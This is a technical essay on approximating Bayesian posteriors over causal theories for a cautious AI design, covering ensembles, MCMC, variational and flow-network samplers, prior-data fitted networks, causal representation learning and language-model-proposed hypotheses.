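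In an earlier thread, *Bengio's Alignment Proposal*, Ryan described an ensemble as basically a small number of samples from the posterior. Izmailov and colleagues' results are evidence against both that description and Skalse's concession. Conventionally trained networks have weights close to zero on the black corners, whereas posterior samples have random weights there. Adding more conventionally trained networks to an ensemble would never produce those random weights. On foggy digits, this kind of difference can mean random guessing instead of 90% accuracy. Ryan's practical conclusion holds up better than his reason for it, because the ensemble was more accurate than the posterior samples. But all the members of an ensemble would ignore an input that never varied in training, so they would give no warning if it turned out to matter.

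Even if an ensemble were a fair sample, it would usually miss improbable hypotheses. Suppose hypotheses with a combined posterior of 1% predict a disaster. Five samples will include none of them 95% of the time, and it takes 299 samples to have a 95% chance of including at least one. One commenter in the earlier thread wanted the full posterior for this reason, so that the user could choose how improbable a warning has to be before the system ignores it. Ryan replied that at such low probabilities some hypothesis will always predict harm, such as one that predicts it whenever humans wouldn't understand what was happening.

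Neither thread offers much direct evidence from language models. One commenter recalled that Adam Gleave, during a 2021 internship at DeepMind, added a small Bayesian classifier to a large language model and found that it did no better than ensembling on the tasks he considered. This is a second-hand account of one experiment, but if a posterior over networks had large practical advantages over a good ensemble, somebody would probably have shown them by now. The case for a posterior over *causal theories* is somewhat different, because those hypotheses are supposed to be better than ordinary networks. Ryan would presumably reply that the benefit then comes from the hypotheses.

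### Combining the two ideas

Gendron and colleagues tried to combine causal reasoning with a Bayesian network. They start from an assumed causal graph in which the setting of a photograph influences both the image and its label, so that a network can learn to recognise elephants by the savannah. To weaken such links, their network adds the features of the image to those of 16 other images, one at a time, and averages the resulting predictions. It repeats this with 16 sampled sets of weights. In simplified form, with $r$ for the features of the image, $x'_i$ for the other images and $w_j$ for the sampled weights:

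$$P(y \mid do(x)) \approx \frac{1}{16 \times 16} \sum_{j=1}^{16} \sum_{i=1}^{16} P(y \mid r, x'_i, w_j)$$

Following Sharma's result, only the final part of the network is Bayesian. A conventional image network, ResNet-18, extracts the features. They tested the combination on CIFAR-10 photographs that they had moved by random amounts:

| | Ordinary ResNet-18 | Causal Bayesian network |
|---|---|---|
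| Original images | 73.9% | 76.3% |
| Small movements | 59.9% | 64.6% |
| Medium movements | 47.1% | 51.0% |
| Large movements | 28.4% | 30.1% |

The new network was more accurate than the ordinary one throughout, but it was already better on the original images, and its advantage was smallest under the largest change. From the first row to the last, its accuracy fell by 46 points, about as much as the ordinary network's. It also did better in most tests that moved from one kind of picture to another, such as from clip art to photographs. An earlier causal network that Gendron and colleagues tested did worse than the ordinary one at every level.

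The study also separately varied how many context images and how many weight samples the network averaged over. Using four context images instead of one clearly improved accuracy. Using more weight samples made almost no difference to accuracy, although training took fewer steps. So the gain in accuracy seems to come mostly from the context images, with little from averaging over Bayesian hypotheses. The network also has only one causal graph, chosen by its designers, and is uncertain only about its weights, so the study doesn't test what happens when a learner keeps several causal theories.

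### How often current models guess

Conventionally trained language models already differ enormously in how readily they admit ignorance. The benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis measures this with a test of factual knowledge in fields such as law, health and engineering. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as

$$\frac{\text{incorrect answers}}{\text{incorrect answers} + \text{partial answers} + \text{questions not attempted}}$$

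It is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model failed to answer correctly. The October figures below come from Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) and the November ones from its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The Claude and GPT models ran at maximum effort.

| Model | Published | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 4% |
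| Gemini 4 Carbon, high effort | October | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October | 50% |
| GPT-6 Astra | October | 50% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November | 55% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 59% |

A model that knows more doesn't necessarily guess less when it doesn't know the answer. Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, 79%, and a net score of 67, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, so it must get about 12% of the questions wrong. Its hallucination rate, the share of the 21% it doesn't get right that are wrong answers, is therefore very roughly 57%. LFM3-1.7B, a much smaller model, has a rate of 8%. The rate also varies with effort, and Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort.

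None of these companies is known to have built its model around a posterior over causal theories, so a low hallucination rate is not by itself evidence for the Bayesian approach. The test also uses factual questions, so it provides little evidence about how a model would behave when the relationships it has learned stop holding. The rate depends both on how accurately a model judges its chance of being right and on how readily it answers when unsure. A model might correctly estimate that its best answer has a 30% chance of being right and give it anyway. Even a learner with a perfect posterior would have a hallucination rate of 100% if its designers made it answer every question in full.

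## Computing a posterior over causal theories

The posteriors so far have covered two or three theories at a time, so they were easy to compute. With more variables, the number of possible causal graphs grows so fast that no computer can score them all. A learner then has to approximate the posterior, and some kinds of approximation error are much more dangerous than others.

### How many graphs there are

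The graphs in question are *acyclic*, which means that following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. OEIS's *Number of acyclic digraphs (or DAGs) with n labeled nodes*, an entry in an online encyclopedia of number sequences, lists how many there are:

| Variables | Acyclic graphs |
|---|---|
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 25 |
| 4 | 543 |
| 5 | 29,281 |
| 6 | 3,781,503 |
| 10 | about 4 × 10¹⁸ |

A computer that scored a billion graphs per second would need about 130 years to score every acyclic graph on ten variables. Drawing arrows at random and discarding the graphs with cycles wouldn't help, because 99.9% of ten-variable graphs drawn this way have cycles, according to *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models* (2013).

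Exact calculation can handle somewhat more variables than listing every graph can. A graph's score is a product with one factor per variable, and each factor depends only on that variable's direct causes. The same factor appears in a huge number of graphs, so a program can compute it once and reuse it. The work still more than doubles with each extra variable, and *Scaling Up Bayesian DAG Sampling* (Nikzad, Zhilkin and colleagues, 2025) puts the practical limit at about twenty variables.

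### Walking from graph to graph

The traditional approximation is *Markov chain Monte Carlo*, a random walk through the graphs. The program starts from any graph $G$ and proposes a small change, such as adding, deleting or reversing one arrow. It moves to the new graph $G'$ with probability

$$\min\left\{1,\; \frac{P(G')\,P(D \mid G')}{P(G)\,P(D \mid G)}\right\}$$

and otherwise stays where it is. The program always accepts an improvement, and it accepts a graph one tenth as probable one time in ten. The formula divides one score by another, so nobody has to add up the scores of all the graphs. In the long run, the share of time that the walk spends at each graph equals that graph's posterior probability.

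In the earlier example of twenty records, an arrow between $X$ and $Y$, in either direction, has 11 times the marginal likelihood of no arrow. With equal priors, the three graphs have weights of 1, 11 and 11, which give posteriors of 4%, 48% and 48%. The walk leaves the empty graph at the first proposal. After that, it accepts every reversal but, on average, only one deletion in eleven.

Suppose the program has 100 complete records from the first hospital and has reached the correct graph, infection → fever → ward. Reversing the first arrow gives the fork, which fits equally well, so the program accepts the change. Reversing the second arrow gives the collider, which fits about five million times worse, so the program almost never accepts it. This does no harm here, because the program can reach all three members of the equivalence class without passing through the collider. In a larger problem,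 two good graphs may differ in many arrows, with only graphs that fit very badly between them. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) mentions this as a weakness of changing one arrow at a time, and Jain and colleagues warn that crossing such a gap can take exponentially long. The samples look reasonable even while the program has yet to cross the gap.

In 2003, Nir Friedman and Daphne Koller proposed walking through *orderings* of the variables instead. If causes must come before their effects, no cycle is possible, and a program can add up the scores of all the graphs that fit a given ordering. Ten variables have only 3.6 million orderings. However, this method is biased towards graphs that fit more orderings. The chain from infection to ward fits one ordering, but the fork fits two, because infection and ward can follow fever in either order. The fork therefore gets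 twice the weight of the chain, although the two are Markov equivalent.

Jack Kuipers and Giusi Moffa removed this bias in *Partition MCMC for inference on acyclic digraphs* (2015) by sampling orderings divided into blocks, but their method takes longer to converge. *Bayesian structure learning and sampling of Bayesian networks* (2021) suggests that the bias may not matter much in practice, because averaging the graphs from an ordering sampler gave results very close to the truth in simulations.

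These walks can now handle fairly large problems. *Towards Scalable Bayesian Learning of Causal DAGs* (2020) reports a sampler that handles a hundred variables. Nikzad and colleagues worked on the simpler walk, which accepts fewer than two proposals in 10,000 on a network of 441 variables. Their program calculates how long the walk would stay put and skips ahead, so it simulates about 580 million steps per second, compared with 3 million for their version of the standard algorithm. Because the walk itself is unchanged, crossing a gap takes as many steps as before, though the program simulates them about 200 times faster. Nikzad and colleagues also stress that they measure how quickly a program approximates the posterior, not whether the arrows are right.

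### Turning graphs into numbers

Most of these samplers need a formula for the marginal likelihood, which exists only for simple mechanisms such as linear equations with Gaussian noise. *DiBS* (Lorch, Schölkopf and colleagues, 2021) was designed to allow mechanisms made of neural networks. It uses a *variational* method, which takes a distribution from a manageable family and adjusts it until it is close to the posterior.

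Such adjustments normally follow a gradient, and an arrow that is either present or absent has none. DiBS therefore gives every variable two lists of numbers, $u_i$ for its role as a cause and $v_i$ for its role as an effect. The probability of an arrow from $i$ to $j$ is

$$P(i \to j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\alpha\, u_i \cdot v_j}}$$

where $\alpha$ controls how close these probabilities are to 0 or 1. The prior then penalises cycles. For a graph on $d$ variables, with $G$ as its table of zeros and ones, the penalty is

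$$h(G) = \operatorname{tr}\!\left[\left(I + \tfrac{1}{d}G\right)^d\right] - d$$

The cyclicity score is zero exactly when the graph has no cycles. With two variables, a single arrow gives 0, and a pair of opposite arrows gives 0.5. DiBS infers graphs and mechanisms together by jointly adjusting a set of candidate solutions. In tests by Lorch and colleagues, it outperformed all the other methods that infer both.

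The penalty discourages cycles but doesn't rule them out. In *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks*, Deleu, Góis and colleagues (2022) ran DiBS on measurements of proteins in immune cells. Of the graphs it sampled, 1.5% contained a cycle, and many others fitted very badly. BCD Nets, another variational method, instead produced too little variety, with only two different graphs in a thousand samples.

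The usual variational objective makes the second fault likely. It minimises

$$\sum_H q(H)\, \ln \frac{q(H)}{P(H \mid D)}$$

where $q$ is the approximation. Suppose the exact posterior gives two theories 50% each. An approximation that drops one of them scores $\ln 2$, or 0.69. An approximation that keeps both, but gives 1% to a third theory whose true posterior is $10^{-100}$, scores 2.2. By this measure, losing half of the posterior is a smaller error than including one absurd hypothesis.

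### Building a graph one arrow at a time

Deleu and colleagues' own method uses a *generative flow network*, a neural network that builds each sample step by step:

1. Start with all the variables and no arrows.
2. Ask the network for the probability of stopping. If it stops, the current graph is the sample.
3. Otherwise, ask the network for the probability of each possible arrow. A mask sets this probability to zero for arrows that are already there and for any that would complete a cycle.
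4. Add the chosen arrow and return to step 2.

For example, once a graph contains infection → fever and fever → ward, the mask leaves infection → ward as the only edge that can still be added. Unlike the penalty in DiBS, the mask guarantees that no sample has a cycle.

Training has to make the network produce each graph in proportion to its reward $R(G)$, which is the prior times the marginal likelihood. If $G'$ is $G$ with one more arrow, the network's probabilities must satisfy

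$$R(G')\,P_B(G \mid G')\,P(\text{stop} \mid G) = R(G)\,P(G' \mid G)\,P(\text{stop} \mid G')$$

Here $P_B$ is a fixed probability of stepping back from $G'$ to $G$. If every arrow is equally likely to be removed, $P_B$ is $1/k$, where $k$ is the number of arrows in $G'$. A network can add $k$ arrows in $k!$ orders, so without this term it would sample graphs with many arrows too often.

In the example with weights of 1, 11 and 11, an untrained network might give each of the three first moves (stop, add $X \to Y$, add $Y \to X$) a probability of 1/3. After adding one arrow, it has to stop. The left side of the condition is then 11 × 1/3 and the right side is 1/3. The training loss is the squared logarithm of their ratio, $(\ln 11)^2$, or about 5.7. It falls to zero when the three probabilities reach the posterior probabilities of 1/23, 11/23 and 11/23.

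The loss uses only the ratio of two rewards, and adding an arrow changes the factor of just one variable, so each training update takes little compute. There are too many possible additions to train on them all, so Deleu and colleagues used additions that the network itself tended to make, plus some random ones, and relied on the network to generalise to the rest. Once trained, the network builds every sample from scratch, so it doesn't have to cross regions of low probability to get from one sample to the next.

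To check the network's results, Deleu and colleagues generated 20 datasets of 100 records on five variables and computed exact probabilities for each by scoring all 29,281 possible graphs. The network's probabilities for individual arrows and for longer causal paths correlated strongly with the exact ones. The network was competitive with Markov chain and variational methods on 20 variables and on 50, the largest number they tried. Its results varied more with 50, partly because it did not fully fit the training condition.

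Their results on the protein data are less encouraging. Researchers usually score methods against a reference graph of 11 proteins and 17 arrows, which biologists don't regard as complete. Deleu and colleagues measured how often a method gives an arrow in this graph a higher probability than one that isn't in it, where guessing would score 50%. With 853 observations, all seven methods scored between 48% and 55%. In a separate test with 5,400 records that included interventions, the generative flow network scored 70%, a Markov chain 67% and the exact posterior 82%. The interventional data presumably helped a good deal, but the approximations still lost much of the information that the exact calculation could extract.

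More data also made the network harder to train, because adding one arrow can then change the score enormously, and the network has to reproduce these jumps. The method therefore works best when data are limited, which is also when a posterior is most useful.

### Adding the mechanisms

A graph alone doesn't predict anything. In 2023, Deleu, Nishikawa-Toomey and colleagues, in *Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters*, added a second phase, in which the network chooses the parameters $\theta$ of every mechanism once the graph is complete. The reward becomes

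$$R(G, \theta) = P(D \mid \theta, G)\,P(\theta \mid G)\,P(G)$$

This no longer contains an average over all possible parameters, so the mechanisms can be neural networks. On five variables with linear mechanisms, the researchers again compared each method's arrow probabilities with the exact ones:

| Method | Typical error (root mean square) | Correlation with exact values |
|---|---|---|
| Markov chain over graphs and parameters | 0.36 | 0.07 |
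| DiBS | 0.31 | 0.74 |
| BCD Nets | 0.22 | 0.82 |
| Two-phase generative flow network | 0.02 | 0.998 |

The Markov chain's result looks very poor for such a small problem. But the chain had to sample parameters as well as graphs, and the number of parameters changes whenever an arrow is added or removed, so the result is weak evidence of how a chain that samples only graphs would perform.

The largest test used 2,628 measurements of 61 genes. The generative flow network's error on new data, measured by negative log-likelihood, was about a quarter of the better Markov chain's. On the protein data, the better Markov chain did 4% better than the network. Nobody knows the exact posterior for 61 genes, so the gene test measured how well the methods predicted new data, not how closely they approximated the posterior.

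A partial check for larger problems is to plot the log-probability of each sampled theory against its log-reward. If the approximation is right, the plot should be a straight line with a slope of 1. The slope was close to 1 with 100 records but not with all 4,200 protein records, where the samples clustered around a few graphs.

### Training on simulated worlds

A generative flow network of this kind learns the posterior for one dataset and must be retrained for each new one. *Amortised inference* can avoid this retraining. *Do-PFN* (2025) defines it as learning the mapping from a dataset to a posterior, so that a network trained once can handle datasets it has never seen.

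*Prior-data fitted networks*, which Samuel Müller and colleagues introduced in 2022, do this for predictions. The programmer writes a simulator that draws a random data-generating process from the prior and produces a dataset from it. The network sees most of the dataset and has to predict a hidden value $y$ from the other variables $x$ in its record. *Causal Foundation Models* (2026) gives the loss, where $q$ is the network's predicted probability:

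$$-\ln q(y \mid x, D)$$

Training repeats this with fresh simulated data each time. When the network later receives a real dataset, it makes predictions without changing its weights.

The earlier example of theories A and B shows why this produces Bayesian predictions. Setting $X$ to 1 makes $Y$ equal 1 with probability 80% under A and 50% under B. Suppose the simulator produces 10,000 datasets of ten experiments from each theory. About 3,020 of A's datasets and 440 of B's will have $Y = 1$ exactly eight times. In those 3,460 datasets, the next experiment gives $Y = 1$ about 76% of the time, so a network minimises its loss by predicting 76%. This is the posterior predictive probability, which the network learns to output without calculating the probability of either theory.

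The best-known network of this kind is TabPFN, which Noah Hollmann and colleagues built for small data tables in 2022. Its simulator draws random structural causal models. *DCD-PFN* (2026) credits this prior with helping TabPFN beat the tree-based methods that usually perform best on such tables. It also lists successors that accept more data or use more varied priors. Bengio's *AI Scientists* essay cites both TabPFN and Deleu's 2022 network as early examples of neural networks that approximate Bayesian calculations.

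TabPFN is some evidence that a prior over causal models helps with ordinary prediction. It's unclear how much of the benefit comes from causality, since the simulator also provides unlimited, varied training data. TabPFN also makes only observational predictions, so it doesn't estimate the effects of interventions.

*Drift-Resilient TabPFN* (2024) adapts the design to distribution shift. In its simulator, a few arrows of each causal model change over time, which builds the sparse mechanism shift hypothesis into the prior. The network uses records from earlier periods to predict later ones. In tests that included ten real datasets, it extrapolated trends better than existing models. It should work as long as real changes resemble the simulated ones, but the prior gives no reason to expect good predictions after a kind of change the simulator never produces.

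### Predicting interventions

A simulator can also generate the outcome of an intervention, which real records rarely show. Two networks from 2025 use such simulated outcomes in training. CausalPFN trains on simulated datasets in which every common cause of the treatment and the outcome is recorded, and estimates the treatment's effect. Do-PFN trains on a wider range of causal models and predicts the outcome of an intervention without being given a causal graph.

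*What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* (2026) compares them in different causal situations. In one, the data include all the common causes. In another, a common cause is hidden, but the data include an intermediate variable through which the treatment has its effect, and a known formula can recover the effect from that. The errors under the default conditions were:

| Method | Common causes recorded | Common cause hidden, intermediate variable recorded |
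|---|---|---|
| CausalPFN | 0.21 | 0.49 |
| CausalFM, a similar network | 0.23 | 0.55 |
| Do-PFN | 0.36 | 0.37 |
| Best method designed for the situation | 0.14 | 0.23 |

CausalPFN's error more than doubled when its assumption was false. Do-PFN was about equally accurate in both situations, but less accurate than CausalPFN where CausalPFN's assumption held. The most accurate method in the first column was a recent TabPFN combined with a standard formula for causal effects, and in the second, an ordinary neural network combined with the formula for intermediate variables. Both methods require somebody to know which situation applies, so knowing the causal structure still improved accuracy more than specialised training did.

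The limits of observational data also apply to Do-PFN. If its simulator produced only theories A and B, equally often, its best answer for $do(X = 1)$ would stay at 65% until it received experimental results. *Frequentist Consistency of Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Causal Inference* (2026) describes a related problem. A simulator implies a prior over the size of the effect. Its programmer may never have examined this prior, and a mismatch with reality can bias the estimates. *Debiased Prior-Data Fitted Networks for Amortized Bayesian Semi-Parametric Inference* (2026) proposes a correction.

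The newest successor, described in *Joint Learning of Factual and Counterfactual Worlds for Causal Prior-data Fitted Networks* (2026), makes fuller use of the simulator. Earlier networks never saw the same simulated patient both with and without treatment, so their estimates of the effect contained the noise of both outcomes. If each outcome has noise of variance $\sigma^2$ and the two noises have correlation $\rho$, the difference between the outcomes has variance

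$$2\sigma^2(1 - \rho)$$

With $\rho = 0.9$, that is a tenth of the variance for unrelated noise, so the network can learn from far fewer simulated patients. But no real trial reveals $\rho$, so such a network's predictions about the spread of individual effects depend on the simulator's assumptions, however much real data it is given.

None of these networks produces a list of theories. DCD-PFN is an attempt to recover the graph itself, and its paper points out that Do-PFN and CausalFM are black boxes that only fit the results of interventions. A user who gets an answer of 65% from Do-PFN can't find out which theories it averaged. Bengio's rule is to reject an action if any plausible theory predicts major harm. Applying it requires access to the individual theories, so a network that returns only averages isn't enough.

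### Missing hypotheses

Bengio divides the errors of an approximate posterior into three kinds. The approximation can include hypotheses that the data rule out, give the right hypotheses slightly wrong probabilities, or miss a hypothesis that is quite probable. All three appeared in the tests above. DiBS sampled graphs that fitted very badly, the two-phase network gave inaccurate weights on the full protein data, and BCD Nets reduced a varied posterior to two graphs.

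Spurious hypotheses mostly make a cautious learner too cautious. It may reject a safe action because an absurd theory predicts disaster, but it still considers the correct theory. A programmer can also catch spurious hypotheses easily by sampling hypotheses from the network and scoring them against the data, then train the network to avoid the bad ones. Bengio suggests using the training error to estimate how inaccurate the weights are and adding a margin of safety.

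A missing hypothesis makes the learner confidently wrong. If a network has lost theory B, it predicts with no sign of disagreement that setting $X$ to 1 will make $Y$ equal 1 with a probability of 80%, although theory B is equally probable and gives 50%. If theory B is the one that predicts a catastrophe, the learner's predictions provide no grounds for caution.

Drawing more samples from the network won't reveal the gap. If the network gives theory B a probability of one in a billion, a million samples have a 0.1% chance of including it. Comparing log-probabilities with log-rewards doesn't help either. A network that has lost half of the posterior gives every remaining theory twice its proper probability, which moves the whole line up by $\ln 2$ and leaves its slope at exactly 1. We could detect this shift only if we knew the total reward of all theories, which nobody can compute. Deleu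 and colleagues acknowledge the problem when they describe their 2023 network as accurate "*at least* around the modes it captures", where a mode is a peak of the posterior.

The approximation has failed to find the true hypothesis, which fits the data well and, unlike in misspecification, is among the candidates.

Bengio's main remedy is to train on hypotheses from a source that explores more widely than the network's own samples. The random arrows in Deleu's 2022 training are a simple version of this. They work with five variables, but ten variables allow 4 × 10¹⁸ graphs, and random exploration will visit only a minute fraction of them. The other remedy relies on a missing hypothesis being easy to recognise once somebody names it. We can compute its prior and its fit, and if they are high while the network's probability is low, the network needs correcting. Bengio therefore wants the system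 to consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it would miss only theories that humans have missed too. Language models might propose further candidates. This second remedy seems more promising, although it protects least against dangers that no human has thought of.

Bengio adds that more computation could in principle reduce these errors to zero, and that a system could keep searching for hypotheses while it is in use, as the Go program AlphaGo searches ahead before each move. But we can't tell from a guarantee about unlimited computation how many probable hypotheses a particular network is missing today.

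### Judging an approximate posterior

With more than a few variables, researchers can't compare an approximate posterior with the exact one, so they usually simulate data from a known graph and measure how close graphs sampled from the approximation are to the known graph. The most common measure is the *expected structural Hamming distance*, the average number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to turn a sampled graph into the true one.

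This measure can give a better score to a method that conveys no uncertainty than to the exact posterior. Suppose there are ten possible arrows, and the data leave each with a 20% chance of being real, independently of the others. A sample from the exact posterior includes each arrow 20% of the time, so it is wrong about a given arrow with probability 2 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.32 and makes 3.2 errors on average. A method that always returns an empty graph makes only two errors on average.

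The same thing can happen with real data. On the 853 protein observations, BCD Nets had the lowest distance of the seven methods, 18.1, with an average of only four arrows per graph. But the reference graph has 17 arrows, so an empty graph would have had a lower distance, 17, than any of the methods.

*Challenges and Considerations in the Evaluation of Bayesian Causal Discovery* (Karimi Mamaghan, Tigas and colleagues, 2024) tested eight such measures on problems with five variables, where the exact posterior is available. With only five records, the exact posterior itself scored worse than some of its approximations. The usual measures' rankings of the methods had little or no relation to how close each method was to the exact posterior. With 100 records the agreement was much better, especially when the data could determine the direction of the arrows. The measures therefore fail when data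 are scarce or several graphs fit equally well, which is when a posterior is most useful.

The study also found that none of the methods it tested approximated the exact posterior well, even on five variables. Those methods included DiBS and BCD Nets but not Deleu's two-phase network. DiBS usually reported far too little uncertainty, and on one type of graph with little data it returned no arrows. In a further test that added the results of interventions in small batches, the uncertainty of some methods shrank as it should, but that of DiBS did not necessarily shrink.

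Researchers already knew about part of the problem. *Variational Causal Networks* (2021) noted that the exact posterior wouldn't get a perfect score, because it spreads its probability over a Markov equivalence class. *SVI-DAG* (2026) converts every graph to its equivalence class before measuring the distance. This removes the unfair penalty for arrows whose direction the data can't determine, but the empty graph would still get the best score in the example with ten arrows.

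Karimi Mamaghan and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is to use each method to choose experiments, add the results to the data, and apply the usual measures once little uncertainty remains. The other is to use each method to estimate the effect of an intervention and compare the estimate with the true effect. Both test whether a posterior is useful, and the second doesn't require knowing the true graph. Their comparison covers only linear mechanisms with no hidden common causes, so it is unclear how well any of these measures work for the more complicated theories Bengio has in mind.

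## Where the variables and the hypotheses come from

The methods in the last section all began with a table that had one column per variable. Hospital records come in that form because people had already decided to record things like fevers and infections. A learner that starts from pixels or text has to find the variables before it can draw causal arrows between them. It also needs a source of candidate causal theories, since no program can score every graph on even ten variables.

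### Variables without labels

In *causal representation learning*, researchers try to recover causal variables, and preferably the graph that links them, from raw data such as images. They usually assume that latent variables $Z$ follow a structural causal model, and that a fixed process $g$, such as a camera, turns them into the data, $X = g(Z)$. The learner observes only $X$.

Without further assumptions the task is impossible. Suppose a heater's setting $H$ affects a room's temperature $T$:

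$$
\begin{aligned}
H &= U_H \\
T &= H + U_T
\end{aligned}
$$

Two badly wired sensors record only the mixtures $H + T$ and $T - H$. In a rival theory, two quantities $A$ and $B$ are causally unrelated, and the sensors record $2A + B$ and $B$. If $A = H$ and $B = U_T$, the rival theory gives exactly the same readings, even though it has no arrows and its second variable is an odd one, the amount by which the room is warmer than the heater's setting.

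The same trick works on any causal model. Treating the noise terms as the variables and moving all the arrows into $g$ leaves the data unchanged, so collecting more readings won't help tell the two models apart.

Suppose an engineer takes control of the temperature and sets it to values unrelated to the heater. In the true theory, this removes the arrow from $H$ to $T$. In the rival theory, $B = T - H$ now depends on $A$, although it didn't before. Replacing a mechanism with outside control can remove arrows but can't create them, so the rival theory is wrong. Changing only the heater's setting wouldn't have distinguished the theories, because $A$ would have changed and $B$ wouldn't, which both theories allow.

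Squires and colleagues proved in 2023 that this works in general when both the causal model and $g$ are linear. According to *Concept Modulation Models* (2026), they showed that one such intervention per latent variable is sufficient to recover the model and, in the worst case, necessary.

Even then the learner can't recover everything. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026) gives the usual definition of success:

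$$Z_j = \psi_j\big(Z^*_{\pi(j)}\big)$$

Here $Z^*$ are the true variables, $\pi$ reorders them, and each $\psi_j$ is an invertible function of a single variable. A learner that succeeds in this sense may have found a quantity that rises whenever the temperature rises, but it can't identify that quantity as temperature or convert it into degrees. Under weaker conditions, it can separate blocks of variables from one another, but not the variables within a block.

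### Weaker requirements

Intervening on a variable is hard before anyone knows it exists, so much of the research looks for conditions that are easier to meet. In 2022, Brehmer and colleagues used pairs of observations from before and after an unknown intervention. CITRIS, also from 2022, uses sequences of images and a record of which variable somebody changed. A 2023 result allows $g$ to be nonlinear and doesn't require knowing which variable each intervention changed, but the latent model must be linear with Gaussian noise.

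Differences between environments can replace deliberate interventions. *Causal Representation Learning from General Environments under Nonparametric Mixing* (2026) proves that a learner can recover the whole latent graph if the mechanisms vary enough, even when several of them change at once. However, each recovered variable may be mixed with some of its direct causes. *TRACE* (2026) gives a similar theorem for processes that unfold over time, in which the learner recovers each variable separately. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* describes another result that also requires a reference condition in which the causal influences disappear.

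*Discrete Causal Representation Learning* (2026) assumes discrete latent variables with sparse links to the observed data, and needs neither interventions nor several environments. The sparsity assumption may suit a questionnaire, where each answer plausibly reflects one or two underlying traits. It suits pixels less well, because moving one object can change thousands of them.

These theorems assume unlimited data that meet the stated conditions, and the raw data alone usually aren't enough to check those conditions. Tests of the methods therefore rely on artificial scenes. *Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026), for example, is about living cells, but it tests whether its method recovers the right variables on a standard set of rendered images whose true variables are known.

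There may be no single correct list of variables. A neuroscientist can model a neuron as a set of ion channels or as a switch with a threshold, and the better description depends on what they want to predict.

### A posterior over hidden variables

If the data are consistent with several sets of variables and arrows, a Bayesian learner should keep a posterior over all of them. In *Learning Latent Structural Causal Models*, Subramanian, Annadani and colleagues (2022) tried to do this for the variables, the graph and the strengths of the arrows together. The obvious difficulty is that the right variables and the right graph are each hard to find without the other.

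Their method starts from the theory instead of the image:

1. Draw a causal theory from the current approximate posterior, in the form of an ordering of the variables, a strength for each arrow and a noise level.
2. For each image, look up which variables the experimenter set, and delete the arrows into them.
3. Generate values for the latent variables from what is left of the theory.
4. Feed those values to a neural network that produces an image, and compare it with the real one.
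5. Adjust both the network and the posterior to improve the match, with a penalty for moving far from the prior.

Step 3 avoids the circularity by generating the variables without using the image. This is a drastic simplification, since an image normally contains a lot of information about their values.

On artificial vectors and on images from a simulated chemistry environment, the method recovered variables, graphs and strengths better than two other networks. It also produced images for interventions absent from its training data. But the comparison was not demanding, because Subramanian and colleagues knew of no other method for this task and one of the two networks assumes that the latent variables are unrelated.

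The setting also favored the method. The method must be given the variables that each intervention changed, and this information in effect reveals how many variables there are. All mechanisms are linear, with Gaussian noise of equal variance. Peters and Bühlmann proved in 2014 that, under that assumption, observations alone determine the direction of every arrow once the variables are known. The posterior has much the same form as that of BCD Nets, whose samples varied too little on the protein data.

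### From pictures to graphs

A more practical approach is to tell the learner what the variables are and let it learn only how to read them from pictures. *Intervene, Calibrate, Discover* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) does this for simulated scenes with objects such as dominoes, gears and springs. A network learns to estimate each variable from labelled images. The estimates may be on a slightly wrong scale, so the program then sets each variable to known values and learns a correction from the resulting pictures. After that, it searches for the causal graph.

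In a controlled test with dominoes, the program recovered the true graph from 1,800 extra pictures taken under interventions. With the same number of extra observational pictures, it could not determine the direction of six arrows. The theory predicts this, because Markov equivalent graphs can't be told apart using observational data alone.

The full system made no errors in the graph in two of eight test settings, and between four and nine in each of the others. An older method made fewer errors with balances and gears. So learning a graph of modest size from simulated pictures is not yet reliable, even when the variables are named in advance and every intervention is verified.

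Ding and colleagues also found that selecting interventions strategically was no more efficient than testing the variables in turn. This makes sense, since every variable needed testing anyway. Selection should matter more when there are far more possible experiments than anyone can run.

### Asking a language model for theories

Words, unlike pixels, already name variables, so the Scientist AI design uses statements in ordinary language as its variables. Language models have also been trained on a large part of the scientific literature, which makes them a natural source of hypotheses, as Bengio suggested.

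*A Probabilistic Framework for LLM-Based Model Discovery* (Wahl, Schenk and colleagues, 2026) combines this idea with Bayesian weighting. In its algorithm, ModelSMC, a language model proposes and refines candidate models, and each candidate's weight depends on how well it fits the data. Kevin Murphy, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, goes further in *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) by letting the program choose its own experiments. His language model only suggests theories, while ordinary numerical code fits and weights them, picks the next experiment and makes the predictions.

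The main test is ChemBench, a set of 57 simulated chemical reactions. The agent has to find a formula that gives the speed of a reaction from seven inputs, including concentrations, temperature and acidity. It starts with three measurements and chooses 22 more, one at a time.

The first list of theories contains nine textbook formulas and up to twelve suggestions from the language model, GPT-5.6-Luna. Each has unknown constants, so the program scores it by its marginal likelihood.

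*Sequential Monte Carlo* estimates this with a set of trial values, or particles, whose weights change as results come in. Suppose a theory's only unknown is the chance that a stimulus makes a neuron fire, and there are three particles, at 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, with equal weights. Their average prediction for the first trial is 0.5. The neuron fires. Multiplying each weight by that particle's prediction, and rescaling, gives weights of 0.13, 0.33 and 0.53. The prediction for the second trial is now 0.62, and the neuron fires again. The theory's marginal likelihood is 0.5 × 0.62 = 0.31, and a rival theory that fixes the chance at 0.5 gets 0.25. In symbols, with $W_i$ for the weights before the latest experiment and $L(\theta_i)$ for the probability that particle $i$ gave to its result:

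$$P(D_{\text{new}} \mid m) = P(D_{\text{old}} \mid m) \times \sum_i W_i\, L(\theta_i)$$

When a few particles have nearly all the weight, the program copies those and drops the rest. Copying doesn't create new values, so after many rounds the particles can cluster and make the theory look more certain than it is.

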